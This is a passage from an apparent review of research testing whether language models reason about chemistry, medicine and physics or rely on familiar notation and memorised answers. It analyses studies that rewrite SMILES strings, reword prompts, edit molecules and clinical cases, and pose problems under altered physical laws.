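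The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before answering. At medium effort, the same model's score fell only from 25.0% to 23.5%. Longer reasoning had raised its score on ordinary strings, but on the strings with new ring numbers it scored lower than at medium effort. A simple inability to read the new numbers is unlikely to explain this, because the model read them well enough when it reasoned for less time. A longer trace may give it more chances to lose track of an unfamiliar label, or it may run out of tokens. Bartmann and colleagues found that, across the ten best models, wrong answers were longer on average than right ones, but hard questions generally lead to both longer answers and more errors.

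### Why the chemistry models are hard to judge

The chemistry-tuned models should be the most interesting case, since their narrow training raises the suspicion of pattern matching. However, they gave so few correct answers that rewriting could not lower their scores much. They scored between 1.3% and 12.8% on canonical counting questions, and rewriting moved the scores in both directions. LlaSMol's accuracy rose by 125% when its strings were both randomised and Kekulized, but only from 1.3% to 3.0%. ChemDFM-R, the best of them, fell from 12.3% to 10.4% when the rings were renumbered, which is within the range of chance if one treats the two scores as independent.

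Ten of the chemistry models could be compared with the general models they were fine-tuned from, and eight of them scored lower. TxGemma-27B scored 4.9% overall, compared with 6.9% for the model it was fine-tuned from. ChemDFM-R was the clearest exception, scoring 8.6% compared with 6.5%. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that narrow chemistry training systematically hurts models' ability to work out structures.

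Some of that harm is to the form of the answer. On average, the chemistry models gave a valid type of answer, such as a whole number when the question asked for a count, 18 percentage points less often than their parent models. The researchers' scoring program accepted correct numbers in unexpected formats, but it couldn't give credit for a response that contained no number. Failure to follow an instruction is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence about how a model represents molecules.

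GPT-OSS 120B at high effort correctly answered 46.8% of the counting questions and 42.5% of the questions about atom positions, which suggests that when it counts correctly it has usually found the right atoms. ChemDFM-R fell from 12.9% to 2.8%. It may be using a shortcut to count without locating the atoms, but the drop could also reflect the answer format, since a list of positions is harder to produce than a single number.

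### Rewording the instruction

A researcher can also leave the molecule unchanged and rephrase the question. Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChemDIRT* for tasks ranging from counting carbons to predicting reaction products. They tested 23 models on a benchmark of 4,484 examples in 33 combinations of task and representation. For most tasks, they had GPT-5 Pro write ten versions of the instruction, checked by hand that all ten asked for the same thing, and used four.

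The effects were largest on ClinTox, a set of compounds labelled by whether they failed clinical trials because of toxicity. One wording was a question about whether the compound failed for that reason, and another was an instruction to classify the molecule by clinical trial toxicity. Across four such wordings, accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 90.5% for Llama3, from 9.5% to 82.4% for Falcon, and from 23.6% to 89.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

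Llama3's lowest and highest scores, 9.5% and 90.5%, correspond to 14 and 134 of the test's 148 compounds. A model that gave every compound the same answer would get these scores if 14 compounds had one label and 134 had the other. Llama3 therefore probably called almost every compound toxic under one wording and almost every compound safe under another. If so, the 81-point swing doesn't measure how phrasing affects Llama3's chemical reasoning, because neither wording elicited any. GPT-5.6-Luna's scores fit this pattern less closely, but even its best score is slightly below what it would get by always giving the more common label.

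Other models appear to have given the same answer under every wording. On the four tasks that ask for a yes-or-no property of a molecule, Gemma2 scored 54.6%, 23.0%, 90.5% and 70.0%, with no variation between instructions. Galactica scored 45.4%, 77.0%, 9.5% and 30.0%. The two models' scores on each task add up to 100%, as they would if one model always said no and the other always said yes. Both models would pass an answer-preserving test perfectly, because they would give the same answer if someone rewrote the molecule, reversed the string or replaced it with a different compound.

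Specialist models' scores varied much less on the tasks they were trained for. Chem-R predicted 64.5% of reaction products correctly from SMILES, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across the four wordings, but on ClinTox it averaged 46.5% with a standard deviation of 18.1 points. ChemDFM-R scored 68.0% on reactions, with a standard deviation of one point. So wording need not be a serious problem for a fine-tuned reaction model, at least when the instruction still clearly asks for a product. But the models could be this consistent either because they understand the reaction or because they treat any prompt containing reactants as the task they were trained for.

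Inae and colleagues didn't compare the variation across wordings with the variation across repeated runs of a single wording, so some of it may be ordinary randomness. They also capped answers at 128 tokens (short pieces of text), or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. This leaves little room for reasoning, so ChemDIRT mainly tests quick answers. Under these limits, Claude Sonnet 5 counted carbon atoms correctly 13% of the time. In MolecularIQ, GPT-OSS 120B at high effort correctly answered 87% of the counting questions about composition, which include counting carbons. The models and molecules differ, but the gap is so large that the room for reasoning probably accounts for much of it.

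### Strings against systematic names

Chemists also identify molecules by systematic names, which follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). The systematic name for nicotinamide is pyridine-3-carboxamide. The name and the string contain the same information, but they make different parts of it easy to find. Anyone who knows the word "pyridine" can tell from the name that the molecule has a ring containing a nitrogen atom, whereas the string lists every atom and requires no vocabulary beyond the symbols.

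Inae and colleagues gave models several tasks with molecules written as names and as SMILES, and neither form was better on all of them. Kale-Chem, a chemistry model, was 27.3 percentage points more accurate with names at deciding whether two representations showed the same molecule. Mistral was 16.3 points more accurate with names at counting rings. Llama2 was 13.3 points more accurate with SMILES at judging which of two molecules was more similar to a third, but its average on that task was 49.6%, about the same as guessing.

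These gaps show that the models' skill at a task depends on the notation. Most of these models did better in at least one notation, so the gaps don't mean that they lack the skill. The comparison also doesn't support the idea that SMILES is simply a bad format for language models.

Translating between names and SMILES is a more direct check on whether a model can read a string. ChemDFM-R turned 77.7% of names into the right SMILES, and 72.2% of SMILES into a name for the right structure. RetroDFM-R, which specialises in working back from a product to its starting materials, had the highest score of all 23 models on that task, with 68.5% exact matches from SMILES input. Yet it got only 1.8% of the translations from name to SMILES right, returned nothing usable in the other direction, and scored zero at predicting products from reactants. It clearly extracts a great deal from a SMILES string,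 but it can apply this to hardly anything except the task it trained on. Testing it only on that task would not reveal this limitation, however the question was phrased.

### Knowing a compound but not its string

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tried to separate chemical knowledge from command of the notation. Their main test has 203 hard questions, mostly in organic chemistry. The best of ten models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 27.8% of the points, compared with 36.3% for human experts. To find out why scores were so low, the researchers wrote a second set of 50 simple questions, each requiring one skill.

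The models that reason before answering got about 90% of the questions on chemical properties right. The ten models scored between 44.5% and 78.8% when converting a common name such as quinine into a systematic name, and between 29.4% and 56.6% when converting a common name into SMILES. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can usually connect a compound with its properties once they recognise it, and that SMILES is the main bottleneck.

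The diagnosis is plausible, and it gives a reason not to assume that a model lacks information about a compound because it writes the wrong string. But it applies more to writing SMILES than to reading a supplied string, which is a different task. To write the string for quinine, a model must retrieve a complicated structure, including its three-dimensional arrangement, and encode it without error. A model can also learn quinine's properties from encyclopaedia articles without deriving them from any structure, so the 90% doesn't measure reasoning either.

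Hu and colleagues also report that differences in performance on SMILES questions account for about 82% of the variance in the models' total scores. This is weak evidence that SMILES is especially hard, because questions that require the model to generate a structure carry 172 of the test's 262 points. Those questions would account for most of the differences between models even if SMILES were no harder than anything else.

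### A model that improved when its input was scrambled

In materials science, the input is often a description in ordinary sentences, which a researcher can reorder or cut. In *Evaluating the performance and robustness of LLMs in materials science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made both changes to the descriptions given to LLM-Prop. LLM-Prop is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to predict a crystal's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material. One program writes the descriptions from the crystal structure in highly standardised sentences. Another then replaces every number, including bond lengths and angles, with the same placeholder, so the model receives only the words.

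Wang and colleagues shortened the descriptions by keeping sentences from the beginning, from the end, from both ends inwards, or in random order. Shuffling improved the predictions when the descriptions were heavily shortened, although one would expect a shuffled description to be harder to use.

Shuffling may have improved the predictions by changing which sentences the model received. If a researcher keeps only a small part of the text, the original order preserves only the opening, while a shuffle takes sentences from the whole description. Some of the later sentences may be more useful for predicting the band gap, which would help the model despite the disorder. To separate the effect of sentence order from the effect of sentence selection, a researcher would have to keep the same sentences and change only their order.

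Even if this explanation is right, the result is worrying, because a model that does well with a handful of sentences in random order can't be relying much on how the description fits together. A simple count of telling words and phrases would behave the same way. The result also shows a problem with the usual scoring of these tests, which counts a drop in accuracy against the model and treats anything else as robustness. If the answer should stay the same, an improvement is as unexpected as a loss. It means that accuracy on the orderly text depended on something other than the facts about the crystal, such as how closely the input resembled the full-length descriptions used in training. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that the effect could help researchers distil predictive models.

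Their work on steel contains a second example of false stability. They gave general models the composition of a steel and asked for its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. The prompt also listed 5 to 25 other steels with their strengths. The choice of examples doesn't change the actual strength of the steel being asked about, but when the examples were unlike that steel, the models often returned the same number for different steels. As with Gemma2's constant answers, a test that only rewrote the composition would not have revealed the problem.

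### Cannot reason, or cannot read?

If a model's accuracy drops when the same molecule is written differently, its answers depend on the notation. The model may still have been reasoning about the molecule. Many chemists who can predict a reaction from a drawing would struggle to do so from a long SMILES string, even though they understand the reaction.

How much a failure counts against a model's chemistry should depend on what the rewriting requires. To read a Kekulized string correctly, the model must recognise an aromatic ring from its bonds, which takes chemical knowledge. A failure there should count more than a failure on renumbered rings, since the numbers have no chemical meaning. Mixing the units in a physics or materials question similarly adds a step. Wang and colleagues point out that 0.1 nanometres and 1 ångström are the same length, but a model that has to convert between them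 must do an extra calculation.

Reading errors and reasoning errors also look different in a model's reasoning trace. Bartmann and colleagues rated 300 traces from questions that no model had answered correctly. The models generally handled basic SMILES and the layout of rings, but made mistakes when they had to recognise functional groups, assign properties to them, or work out the three-dimensional arrangement around an atom. For that last task, they often read the answer directly from the @ and @@ symbols in the string. Those symbols depend on the order in which the string lists the neighbouring atoms, so finding the correct label requires a further set of rules. On these questions, then, the models could mostly read the strings but could not reason correctly about the chemistry. These were the hardest questions, though, so the results may not explain why a model gets a question wrong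 after answering it correctly in canonical form.

For answers lost when the notation changes, a separate check of whether the model can read the new string is more informative. Suppose a model predicts a product correctly from canonical SMILES but wrongly from a randomised string. If it also fails to name the functional groups in the randomised string, the wrong product is no evidence about its knowledge of reactions. If it names them correctly and still predicts the wrong product, misreading the string no longer explains the error, and it is much more likely that the original success depended on a familiar string. Adding the systematic name to the prompt would be another check, because a model with the relevant chemical knowledge should predict the right product once the name identifies the molecule.

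In everyday use, a laboratory could avoid the problem by converting every string to canonical form with a program before the model receives it. That would raise the model's accuracy on unusual strings without changing how it arrives at its answers, which is a good reason not to treat accuracy on rewritten strings as a direct measure of reasoning.

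## Small changes that alter the correct answer

A model that gives the same answer for every molecule, as Gemma2 apparently did, passes every test whose edits preserve the correct answer, but edits that change the correct answer reveal this flaw. Suppose a researcher pairs each toxic compound with a nearly identical harmless one. The model is right about one compound in each pair, so its accuracy is 50%. If the researcher gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right, the model scores zero.

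To test for reasoning, a researcher needs to know the correct answer to the edited question and check whether the model gives it, because even an untrained network's output changes when its input is edited. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts molecules. Making the same chemical edit to different molecules shifted the pretrained models' embeddings in a consistent way, but these models did no better on this measure than a copy with random weights. The untrained copy's output roughly reflected how many of each symbol a molecule's SMILES string contained, so swapping one symbol for another always had a similar effect. The copy couldn't distinguish the para version of a molecule from the meta version, because their strings contain the same symbols in a different order. The pretrained models, meanwhile,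 produced very different embeddings for different SMILES strings of the same molecule.

### Counting edits to a molecule

Chemists can treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them, usually leaving out the hydrogens. The graph edit distance between two molecules is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one atom or one bond. For example, replacing the oxygen in ethanol (CCO) with sulfur gives the foul-smelling compound ethanethiol (CCS), so the distance between the two is one.

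Researchers don't all count in the same way. *Critical Mass* (2026) uses a version that counts bonds only. It gives a single bond a weight of 1, an aromatic bond 1.5, a double bond 2 and a triple bond 3. It then matches atoms of the same element in molecules A and B, and adds up the differences:

distance = (total weight of bonds found in only one molecule) + (sum of |*w*A − *w*B| over the matched bonds)

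Here *w*A and *w*B are the weights of a matched bond in the two molecules, and the distance is the lowest total over all possible matchings. The table compares the two methods for some changes to ethanol.

| New molecule | Change | Elementary changes | Bond-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanethiol, CCS | Oxygen becomes sulfur | 1 | 2 |
| Acetaldehyde, CC=O | A single bond becomes double | 1 | 1 |
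| Propanol, CCCO | The chain gains a carbon | 2 (an atom and its bond) | 1 |
| Dimethyl ether, COC | The oxygen moves to the middle | 2 | 2 |

Neither method measures how much a change matters chemically. Lengthening ethanol's carbon chain leaves it an alcohol, but changing one bond makes it an aldehyde, which reacts quite differently. *GEDAN* (2025) describes a model that learns how much weight to give each kind of edit instead of using weights fixed in advance.

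### Variants of training molecules

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, tested how far a chemistry model's skill extends beyond the molecules it trained on. They generated variants of training molecules at graph edit distances from one to five and tested models on three tasks: predicting how drug-like a molecule is, writing its systematic name, and writing the molecule from its name. Because each variant is close to a training molecule, a model that has learned the task in general should have little trouble with the variants.

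The variants had to be syntactically valid. A program can produce one by converting a SMILES string into a graph, changing an atom or bond, checking that no atom has too many bonds, and writing the result as a new string. This requirement is fairly weak, because the new string may still describe a molecule that nobody has ever made or one that would fall apart immediately.

However, nobody has to make the molecule to know the correct answer. QED, the measure of drug-likeness, combines eight features of a structure, such as its molecular weight and number of aromatic rings, into a score between 0 and 1. Software can calculate this score for any valid structure. Systematic names follow published rules, so software can also convert between a name and a structure.

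Li and colleagues report that even a single edit can substantially reduce performance. They conclude that the models have only a narrow "local trust region", the range of structural change within which their answers remain reliable. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the best score by any model at each distance for writing a molecule from its name (*iupac to molecule translation*), as well as the best results for QED.

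| Edits | Name to molecule: similarity to the correct molecule (out of 100) | QED: typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | No comparable figure |
| 1 | 59.6 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 46.8 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 35.3 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 0.129 |

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has the best translation score at every distance except five, where the smaller Qwen3-1.7B does. The score drops by 16 points with the first edit and by three with the fifth, so most of the drop comes early. The error on QED grows more gradually, by about a third between one edit and five. Whether an error of 0.13 is bad depends on how much QED varies among the test molecules, because a model that always gave the average QED would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the QED values.

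The translation scores are more informative, but they don't show what kind of mistake the models make. They measure how many structural features the model's answer shares with the correct molecule. A model that is given a variant's name but writes the training molecule still gets substantial credit, because the two molecules differ by a single edit. A model that recites training molecules could therefore score about the same as one that works out each structure from its name but makes errors. Counting how many wrong answers match the training molecule would distinguish these cases.

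Edited molecules may also be harder to name, because repeated random edits tend to produce combinations of atoms that chemists rarely make, with long and unusual names. A single edit can still give an easy name. For example, replacing the ring nitrogen of nicotinamide with carbon changes its systematic name from pyridine-3-carboxamide to benzamide. The decline from one edit to five probably reflects this growing unfamiliarity as well as distance from the training molecules. A useful control would be a set of real molecules, unrelated to the training data, with names as long and unusual as those of the variants. If a model did equally badly on them, the edits themselves would not be the cause.

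### A property that a model can count

A researcher can also leave the molecules alone and change the quantity that the model has to predict. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) reports tests of seven language models on 56 tasks of this kind. The models used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains example molecules with their values and the model has to predict the value for a new molecule without further training. They predicted molecular weight almost perfectly, but got worse when the researchers applied nonlinear transformations to the values. The language models outperformed conventional machine-learning methods on the plain task but did worse than those methods on the transformed ones.

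Molecular weight is the sum of the weights of a molecule's atoms, so a model can estimate it without knowing how the atoms are connected. It can get close by counting the symbols in the molecule's SMILES string, or even by judging the string's length. Ethanol weighs 46.07 units and propanol, with one more C in its string, weighs 60.10, and each further carbon in the chain adds another 14.03. Ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC) contain the same symbols and have the same weight, so this method is right about both. It would not help a model predict that ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at about −24 °C.

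A nonlinear transformation can break the link between string length and target value. Suppose the researcher replaces each molecular weight *w* with (*w* − 100)². Weights of 80 and 120 both become 400, and as molecules get heavier, the target falls until the weight reaches 100 and then rises. A model can no longer succeed by giving longer strings larger numbers and has to work out the new rule from the examples.

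This is good evidence that a near-perfect score on molecular weight doesn't measure a model's grasp of structure, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason about molecules. Adding up atomic weights is the right way to calculate a molecular weight, and a model that did so perfectly could still fail to discover an arbitrary formula from a few examples. The conventional methods also have an advantage on the transformed tasks, because they start with no assumptions about the values.

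Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) studied models' prior expectations in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*. They tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families on three older public datasets. One contains measurements of how well compounds dissolve in water, another contains measurements of how they divide between water and an oily liquid, and the third contains calculated energies for breaking a molecule into its atoms. The researchers hid information in stages, first replacing the name of the property with "molecular property", then removing all mention of chemistry and swapping every SMILES character for an arbitrary one. At each stage they also ran a version with transformed values.

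The main transformation, simpler than the one in the illustration, multiplied each value by −1 and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. This makes a memorised number useless but keeps the relationship between structure and value as simple as before, so greater mathematical difficulty can't explain a drop in performance. A transformation based on sine waves gave similar results.

Busch and colleagues found no evidence that the models were retrieving memorised values verbatim. The models did have considerable prior knowledge, but the amount varied by property. Without any examples, the largest models' solubility predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For the oil–water measurement the correlation was about 0.3 to 0.4, and for the energies it was near zero for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached about 0.53.

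Adding 60 examples to the prompt made the largest models' predictions worse about half the time. With 1,000 examples, the models did better than with none in eight of nine cases. Busch and colleagues think the models struggle to combine a few examples with their prior knowledge. A similar problem could explain part of the deterioration in the 56-task study, because a model whose prior knowledge links heavier molecules to larger values has to disregard that link when the values are transformed. If so, that part of the deterioration reflects an inability to set prior knowledge aside rather than a lack of knowledge about structure.

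### Edits to clinical cases

Medical exam questions suit these tests because a single fact in a patient's history often determines the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked each of six models to edit 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After the model answered a question, the researchers picked another option as the target. The model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the patient's case that would make the target correct, and answer the edited question.

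In one question, a man weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and the doctor wants a concentration of 0.5 units per mL, so the correct dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The target answer for the edited question was 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, changed the patient's weight to 100 kg and then chose 3,000, which is correct for the edited case.

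Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded in this way. The researchers also ran an answer-preserving test on the same questions by adding a sentence with a patient's age, sex and race before the case.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Successful edits | Answers changed by the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
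| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

Accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of success at editing. The DeepSeek model answered 82% of the questions correctly but edited successfully only 10% of the time. OpenBioLLM succeeded more often, though it answered barely half the questions correctly. Medical training doesn't explain the pattern either, since the most accurate model, MedGemma, and the least accurate, OpenBioLLM, are both medical models.

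In 385 of the 672 failures, the model's answer stayed the same after the edit, which was sometimes correct, so the low success rate doesn't mean that the models' answers ignored the edited facts. One question describes a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel and asks which finding is most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman and correctly gave the same answer, because the patient's sex has no bearing on the question. Its mistake was choosing an irrelevant edit. In another 175 failures the model changed too much of the case, and in 104 it restated the target answer instead of changing the facts. The remaining eight were unreadable.

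The choice of targets made the task harder. The researchers always used the first option that differed from the model's original answer, whether or not a small edit could make it correct. In the heparin question this was 3,000 units, which requires a patient of 100 kg. Another option, 30 units, would require a patient of 1 kg. If the model's original answer was wrong, the target could already be correct, in which case no edit was needed.

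Automated judges, mostly GPT-4o mini, decided whether each edit was plausible, and no clinicians checked them. The test is best understood as measuring whether a model can find the fact on which an answer depends. That skill is valuable, and it is harder than answering correctly after someone else changes the fact. To test the easier skill, a researcher could write the edits and work out the answers in advance. For example, if the heparin patient's weight were changed to 80 kg, the correct dose would be 2,400 units, but a model that had memorised the published question might still output 1,500.

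The answer changes that followed the added sentence should also be discounted somewhat. The template for that sentence sometimes contradicted the case, as in "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The models' settings also allowed answers to vary from run to run, and the researchers compared each altered question with a single answer to the original, so some of the changes may be due to chance. OpenBioLLM's rate of 59% is still hard to dismiss, because MedGemma changed only 16% of its answers when given the same flawed sentences.

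In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) left the patient's details unchanged and replaced the correct answer option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. In the heparin question, "none of the other answers" would replace 1,500 units, and the options of 3,000, 6,000 and 30 units would remain. A model that calculates the dose will choose "none of the other answers", while one that picks the option most strongly associated with the case will choose a wrong dose.

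A drop in accuracy after this edit could mean that a model relies on familiar pairings of cases and answers, but the altered questions are also harder. A solver only has to recognise a familiar correct answer to choose it, but has to rule out every alternative or work out the answer independently to choose "none of the other answers". Many medical questions also ask for the "most appropriate" treatment, and once the best treatment is removed, the second best may be a defensible choice. The edit therefore works best on questions like the heparin one, where the remaining options are plainly wrong. Testing doctors on the same altered questions would show how much of any drop comes from the format.

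### Hard chemistry or a remembered answer?

In chemistry, there is a further reason to be careful about blaming memorisation. A small edit can change a molecule's real properties enormously. Removing one carbon from ethanol gives methanol, which can blind a person who drinks even a small amount. Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different properties a property cliff or, when the property is how strongly a drug acts, an activity cliff. One common measure of steepness, the structure–activity landscape index, divides the difference in the property by the dissimilarity of the molecules:

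steepness = |*P*A − *P*B| / (1 − *s*)

*P*A and *P*B are the property values of the two molecules, and *s* is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If two molecules have a similarity of 0.9 and their potencies differ by a factor of 100, which is 2 on the usual logarithmic scale, the steepness is 20. With a similarity of 0.5, the same difference in potency gives a steepness of 4.

Many kinds of models do worse near cliffs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, tested five model designs on QM9, a collection of small molecules with calculated properties, and found errors at least 15% higher in regions with many cliffs. *GraphCliff* (2025) describes a model that uses molecular graphs instead of text to predict how strongly compounds bind to 30 biological targets. Its typical error was 0.62 on ordinary compounds, or a factor of about four, and a little over 0.75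 on cliff compounds, or a factor of nearly six. A much older method, which compares molecules by lists of their structural features, did about equally well on the cliff compounds.

Neither of the last two methods was trained on chemistry text, so memorised text can't explain their larger errors near cliffs. It need not explain a language model's larger error after a one-atom edit to a drug either. But this doesn't show that the language model was reasoning. Cliffs should be especially hard for methods that rely on similarity, and the language model may share that weakness. An expert chemist might do no better without knowing the shape of the protein the drug binds to.

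The objection is much weaker against the molecular perturbation study, because its tasks have few cliffs or none. One edit can change a systematic name a great deal, but the new name follows from fixed, public rules and requires no laboratory work. QED can jump when an edit creates a structural feature on its list of warning signs, but most of its components change gradually. For these tasks, the unfamiliarity of the edited molecules is a better alternative explanation than hard chemistry. Cliffs matter more for the proposed remedy, in-context tuning, because it bases predictions on similar molecules and so may help least when similar molecules have very different properties.

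For measured properties, a researcher can check how hard the task is by giving the same edited molecules to a conventional model. If both models do badly, the chemistry may be hard or the data too sparse. If only the language model does badly, the information needed to answer was evidently available. In the 56-task study, conventional methods did better than language models, which shows that the transformed values were at least partly predictable. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* also reports that the structure–activity landscape index helped predict which approach would do better on a task. The gap between the two approaches thus depends partly on how sharply the property changes between similar molecules, so a comparison on a single property could be misleading.

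A model's wrong answers can also help researchers work out how it reached them. Suppose a model predicts that a drug is potent, and still does so after a one-atom edit that is known to destroy the drug's potency. It may have remembered the original drug, or it may have assumed that similar molecules behave alike. The researcher can then try the same edit on obscure molecules that are unlikely to appear in any training data. If the model makes the same mistake on these, it is probably generalising from similarity. If it goes wrong mainly on famous drugs, and its wrong predictions match the values published for the original drugs, memorisation is the better explanation.

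## Problems set under changed scientific laws

Changing a scientific law makes every remembered answer that depends on it wrong, including those in textbooks, whereas editing a question makes only one wrong. The researcher can state the changed law outright, as Wu and colleagues did when they asked for sums in base 9, or describe what happens in an invented world and leave the model to work out the law. Either way, the model has to predict something new. If it gives the real-world answer instead, it has reverted to what it learned in training.

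If a problem gives observations instead of stating the law, the model has to infer the law before applying it. It may then make a wrong prediction by correctly applying a law it has misidentified. Researchers have to examine inference and application separately to tell which one went wrong.

### Three parallel worlds

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested three general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on problems set in three worlds with changed physical laws. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier objects fall faster and a pushed object stops once the pushing stops. In the third, Decay World, every quantity that an observer measures directly, such as a temperature or the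 width of a swing, shrinks by 1% per second.

Zhang gave the models 10 or 12 observations of each world in everyday language, such as "The instant the pull is released, the block halts where it is", but never told them these laws. In the prompt, Zhang warned that the world's physics might not match the physics the models had learned, and banned words such as "acceleration", "inertia" and "energy" so that familiar vocabulary would not lead the models to apply a familiar theory.

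If a steady push moves a block 10 metres in the first 10 seconds in the F = mv world, the block will have gone 20 metres after 20 seconds, because its speed *v* = *F*/*m* is constant and the distance is *s* = (*F*/*m*)*t*. Under Newton's law, a steady push produces a constant acceleration *a* = *F*/*m*, so the distance from rest is *s* = ½(*F*/*m*)*t*² and doubling the time quadruples it. A block that starts from rest and covers 10 metres in the first 10 seconds will therefore have gone 40 metres after 20 seconds. The table compares the two laws on this and three other situations from the test.

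| Situation | F = mv world | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| A steady push lasts twice as long | Twice the distance | Four times the distance |
| A stone falls from twice the height | Takes twice as long | Takes about 1.4 times as long |
| The same push moves a block twice as heavy over the same distance | Takes twice as long | Takes about 1.4 times as long |
| Someone throws a ball forwards off a cliff | It drops straight down | It follows a curve and lands further out |

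Each run had four stages. In the induction stage, the model proposed rules to explain the observations. In the formulation stage, it rewrote them precisely enough for someone else to apply. It then used the rewritten rules to predict outcomes in new situations, and finally reviewed its own work for errors. Each stage began in a new session that included the model's final answers from earlier stages but not the reasoning behind them, so the model could not use that reasoning to fill in a vague rule.

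Two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, independently judged the answers against criteria Zhang had set in advance. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers for a world, which happened in all three worlds, a person settled the disputed cases. To pass, a run had to succeed at induction, formulation and every prediction. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without repetition or unnecessary length. Each model had five runs per world.

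| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models, as Zhang acknowledges. None of the three models is specialized in physics, so the results also don't show the effect of narrow scientific training.

### Right direction, wrong ratio

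In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions went in the wrong direction or gave the Newtonian ratio, so Newtonian predictions don't explain the low pass rate. GPT-5.5 failed three runs only because its rules were badly organised, and 9 of the 15 runs would have passed if good organisation weren't required. Zhang attributes Gemini's four failures at induction to bringing back F = ma. But in three of those runs Gemini then made correct predictions from its own rules, so any Newtonian content in the rules apparently didn't affect its answers.

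The Aristotelian results are harder to interpret, because the observations are also true of the real world. On Earth, an iron ball dropped from a tower lands before a dried pea, and a cart rolls to a stop. A Newtonian explanation would fit this evidence, but the test counts it as a failure. Some of the required answers also don't follow from the observations, so those questions reward knowledge of Aristotle over reasoning from the evidence. One question describes a feather released in a chamber with no air. The expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist, which Aristotle believed but the observations don't imply. Claude failed this question in one run by predicting that the feather would fall straight down.

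Decay World provides the clearest evidence of reversion. In its observations, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, sealed hot water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds, and a spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. All three quantities fall by about 1% per second; for the spring, (3.7/10)^(1/100) ≈ 0.99. A flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second should therefore be turning at 200 × 0.99^100 ≈ 73 radians per second after 100 seconds.

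The models made 60 numerical predictions in this world. All had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio. Most often, the model had applied the decay to energy and calculated the measured quantity from that. In real physics, a flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. If the energy fell by 1% per second, the speed would fall by only about 0.5% per second, and the flywheel would still turn at about 121 radians per second after 100 seconds. The observations rule this theory out. An energy loss of 2% per second would fit the spring and the top, but not the water. The water's heat energy is roughly proportional to its temperature, so it would have cooled to about 288 kelvin instead of 319.

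Getting the direction right was easy, since everything in the observations shrinks or slows down. Some of the ratios marked wrong may be defensible. One question asks for the radius of a marble's orbit after 60 seconds, but the observations show only that the radius slowly decreases and give no rate for orbits. A model that calculated the radius from a decaying speed could get a different number without contradicting anything it had been given.

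Although the pass rate was zero, the models got 62% of the numerical predictions right. If each prediction had an independent 62% chance of being right, all four in a run would be right only about one time in seven, even before counting failures at the earlier stages.

### Self-review and unreliable judges

Thirty of the 45 runs contained an error in the rules or predictions. In 22 of those 30, the model wrongly reported no errors when it reviewed its work. This happened in 5 of 6 such runs in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. Gemini missed its errors in 12 of 14 runs, Claude in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 6.

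Some errors were hard to find because the review gave the model only its earlier answers, without the original observations, so it could not check its rules against them. It could still check its predictions against its rules, and should have caught a wrong ratio that way. For example, a flywheel speed of 121 contradicts a rule that the speed falls by 1% per second.

The judges were unreliable too. Zhang compared their verdicts with the human decisions on disputed first-round cases in each human-audited world.

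| World | Disputed cases | Human agreed with Claude judge | Human agreed with GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 17 | 3 | 14 |
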